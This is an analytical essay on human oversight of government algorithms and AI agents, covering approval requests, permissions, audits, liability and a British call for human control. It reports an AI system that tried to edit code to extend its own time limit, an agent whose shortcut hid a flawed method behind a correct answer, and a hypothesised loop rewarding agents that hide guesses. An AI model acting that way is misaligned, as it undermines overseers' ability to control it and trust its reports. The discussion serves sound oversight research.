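*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The version of Canada's directive that Green reviewed required a human to make the final decision in federal agency decisions likely to have a high impact. A 2020 Washington State law required "meaningful human review" of important government decisions that use facial recognition, but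 none of the policies defined "meaningful" precisely.

### Reasons to require a person

A person can be held to account. A court or manager can ask an official why they refused a claim, and can discipline them if they had no good reason. This is fair only if the official had the time and authority to decide differently.

A person can also consider circumstances that a program has no way to record. If a program stops someone's benefits because they missed an appointment, an official can accept the explanation that they were in hospital and restore the payments. Public services need consistent rules as well as discretion, and Green sees human oversight policies as an attempt to get both.

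However, a right to appeal to a human reviewer helps only those who use it. If a program wrongly refuses 1,000 people, one in ten appeals, and reviewers correct 80% of those cases, 920 people are still wrongly refused. Green objects that people must request a review after the harm has happened, and that many lack the means or knowledge to do so.

A person can stop an irreversible action if the agent asks for approval before taking it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls asking afterward "notification rather than control".

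Some evidence suggests that overseers can do this work. Green cites an evaluation of an American county that used a program to predict which children were at risk of neglect or abuse. The evaluation found that county staff overrode many of the program's errors.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green considers that county an exception and argues that most research shows people to be poor judges of when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, however, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. Whether they detained too many people depends partly on how one weighs freedom against the risk of crime. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, which is harder to defend.

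An overseer who nearly always agrees with an algorithm may be reviewing it well, though some official guidance regards such an overseer as a rubber stamp. If the algorithm gets 2 yes-or-no decisions in 100 wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides those two and agrees with the other 98. A reviewer who feels obliged to override ten has to turn at least eight correct decisions into wrong ones. If an algorithm needs frequent overriding, Green would improve it or stop using it.

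In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, relying on them to use their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

Green's other main objection is that an overseer makes a bad system look safe and then takes the blame when it fails. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the technology and the police chief all blamed the officers, though the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but more senior people had chosen to give them the system.

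Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one, which is plausible when nobody can find out whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime. But some delegated work is easier to check than to do. Someone can check the dates on a booking in seconds, for example. Green's conclusion is therefore strongest for decisions where the overseer has nothing to compare the output with.

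### A right answer by the wrong method

Scientific work falls in between, because researchers can check a result but also need to know how the agent obtained it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe a biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent them all. Its answer fell within the test's permitted range only because that fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

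Reviewing the steps can take longer than the task is worth. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents worked out which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. Reading them takes about 29 minutes at 250 words a minute, and a person could probably have looked up the answer in that time.

Watching for a few telling signs is much quicker. Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the two lines do not rise and fall in turn, something has gone wrong. But the plot still looks plausible if every label is one frame late. This can happen when an agent moves data between two programming languages, one counting from zero and the other from one.

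The team also debated how much of the method to explain in advance. The agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions and used more computing power with detailed ones. Detailed instructions also take time to write, and a scientist who spells out every step has already done much of the thinking.

Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need to understand the system, see what it does, control it and step in before a mistake becomes serious. They argue that agents mostly provide ways to step in, such as a pause button, which is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Article 14 requires more than these products offer, because overseers must also be able to understand the system and interpret its output correctly. But it doesn't specify how a builder should show that overseers can do either.

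The fruit fly example shows how a correct answer can mask an error, but one laboratory's experience cannot show how often this happens. The laboratory's team examined the agents' work mostly after each run, so the report has little direct evidence on live monitoring. Software developers also do little live monitoring. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that they began supervising well before they gave the agent a task, when they configured what it could do.

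### Overseers who wear out

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that overseers lose skill, as Bainbridge described, and also stop thinking about the requests they receive, out of habit, when most are routine.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, in which developers train agents on users' approvals. Suppose one version of an agent reports that it guessed a price, and another version leaves this out. If tired users approve the second version more often, training will favour agents that hide their guesses. This danger is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that it has happened in a product.

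The evidence for the rest of the argument is uneven. People do approve too readily in experiments, but studies of lost skill in colonoscopy have conflicting results. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but this does not show that they supervise agents badly. Mitchell and colleagues' paper is also not independent support for the Data & Society report, because Samir Passi is an author of both and of the study of software developers.

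One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to use search engines sensibly. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. This is a good answer for agents that send payments or delete files, but a weaker one for agents that only return a draft.

The proposed remedies include having overseers record their own decision before they see the agent's, rotating people between tasks, and barring people from approving work they benefit from. Overseers would also regularly do some of the work without AI, which need not reduce the time saved by much. In the first example of net time freed, delegating an hour-long task saved 33 minutes. If a person does one in ten such tasks by hand, the average saving falls to about 30 minutes.

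Employers could also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever the employer measures.

### Whether to approve every action

Companies developing agents agree that people stop reading frequent approval requests, and conclude that the law should not require them. Anthropic's researchers, quoted by Resilient Cyber, say that rules making people approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic argues that a person should instead be in a position to intervene when it matters. Gomes and McPeak make a similar argument about the coding agent Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

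Passi and Singh answer that some friction is useful, because documentation, reviews and approvals give people an occasion to think, and they ask where to put it. Removing approval requests does not by itself enable anyone to intervene, and it may leave users knowing even less about what the agent is doing. Mitchell and colleagues add that better tools cannot make up for an overseer who is exhausted or lacks the expertise to judge the work.

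In Anthropic's usage records, 80% of actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, but the records don't show how well those safeguards worked.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since neither wants people to approve every step. Article 14 doesn't require that either, except for the double check on identifications. Canada's directive required a human decision in each important case, which might mean one decision about a person's benefits after a computer has taken hundreds of steps. The two sides still disagree about who should have to prove that an overseer can really intervene. That should mainly be up to the company that removes the approval requests, because it has the records and can run the tests.

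### Alternatives to step-by-step approval

Limits on permissions are a good place to start because they need no attention during the run. A shopping agent with a $200 budget cannot lose $2,000, though it can still spend $200 on the wrong things. The limit has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. When Sakana AI tested a system that runs scientific experiments, the system sometimes exceeded its time limit and then tried to edit the code to extend the limit. If limits are very tight, though, the agent will often get stuck and ask for help.

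People could also approve fewer but more important actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an automated version of this that aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or outside the user's own environment. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day and four of them are irreversible, which matches the 0.8% rate in Anthropic's records. Approving all 500 at ten seconds each would take 83 minutes, while approving only the irreversible ones would take 12 minutes, even at three minutes each.

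This works only if the system recognises which actions are irreversible, and many small reversible actions can also add up to serious damage. Yan's experiment showed that a short list does not guarantee careful decisions either. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking the overseer to choose between options instead of accepting a single one, or to say what assumption the approval depends on.

Making more actions reversible reduces the number that need approval. For example, a firm could hold every outgoing payment for 24 hours. But somebody has to notice a mistake within that time, and mistakes get harder to undo as other people build on the result. If an agent enters a wrong delivery date on Monday and three departments have planned around it by Thursday, correcting the date takes less work than redoing their plans.

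Audits can find mistakes that nobody noticed at the time, and an office can plant errors to estimate how many its reviewers miss. Suppose it hides 20 known errors in a week's work and the reviewer finds 12 of them, or 60%. If the reviewer also finds 30 real errors, the best estimate is that there were 50, so about 20 got through. The real number is higher if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. Auditors sometimes have to examine the method as well as the answer. In the fruit fly case, checking only the answer would have passed the agent's work. Auditors need records to examine the method, and Passi and Singh advise organisations to secure access to logs and the right to an independent review before they adopt an agent.

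Liability gives whoever has to pay a reason to prevent harm. Passi and Singh warn that users may become "liability sponges", absorbing the blame for other people's design failures. Making the nearest employee liable would do little to improve the agent, but making its builder liable could help, at least with faults the builder can prevent.

Insurance helps make sure that victims get paid, though it cannot reverse harms such as a wrongful arrest. Copies of one agent are also hard to insure because they can all fail at once. If 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year, an insurer can expect $10 million in claims, but a failure at every firm would cost $1 billion. The insurer would have to limit its cover or hold very large reserves. It would also struggle to set a price, because there is little data on how often agents fail.

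Someone could also check the system and its human oversight before anyone uses it. Green wants government agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that its overseers can do their job, and to get public review and approval before adopting it. This might have stopped Robodebt, because the agency would have had to defend its legal basis, and it turned out to have none. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an independent body issue certificates describing how an agent behaves. Both ideas suit systems that stay the same for years. If an agent's underlying model changes every few months, its certificate may describe a version that nobody uses any more, and repeating the approval after each change would take much of the attention it was supposed to save.

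### The British call for human control

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

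The immediate concern was AI that builds more capable AI without human involvement. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the prime minister's exchange with a parliamentary committee, in which Burnham quoted a letter from the government's AI Security Institute. The institute believed, with high uncertainty, that AI "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". But the principle covers all AI systems, and Burnham asked for "control at every level", so it would presumably also apply to agents that do office work or drive cars.

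The announcement does not define control. If control means that a person decides each action, the requirement would bar driverless cars from braking by themselves. If it means only that someone can switch a system off, Robodebt would have met the requirement, since officials could have stopped it at any time in more than four years. It is also unclear whose control counts, since a robotaxi may be doing what its company and passenger want while it blocks an ambulance.

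The guardrail on independent checks does not specify what the experts may see and publish. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham described the four principles as the start of a conversation, and the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

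Those standards could define control by its results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether overseers detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how much mental effort this takes, and whether the system recovers. For example, a regulator could have a company plant a fault in a running system on an ordinary working day, then record how long somebody takes to notice and how much of the damage they undo.
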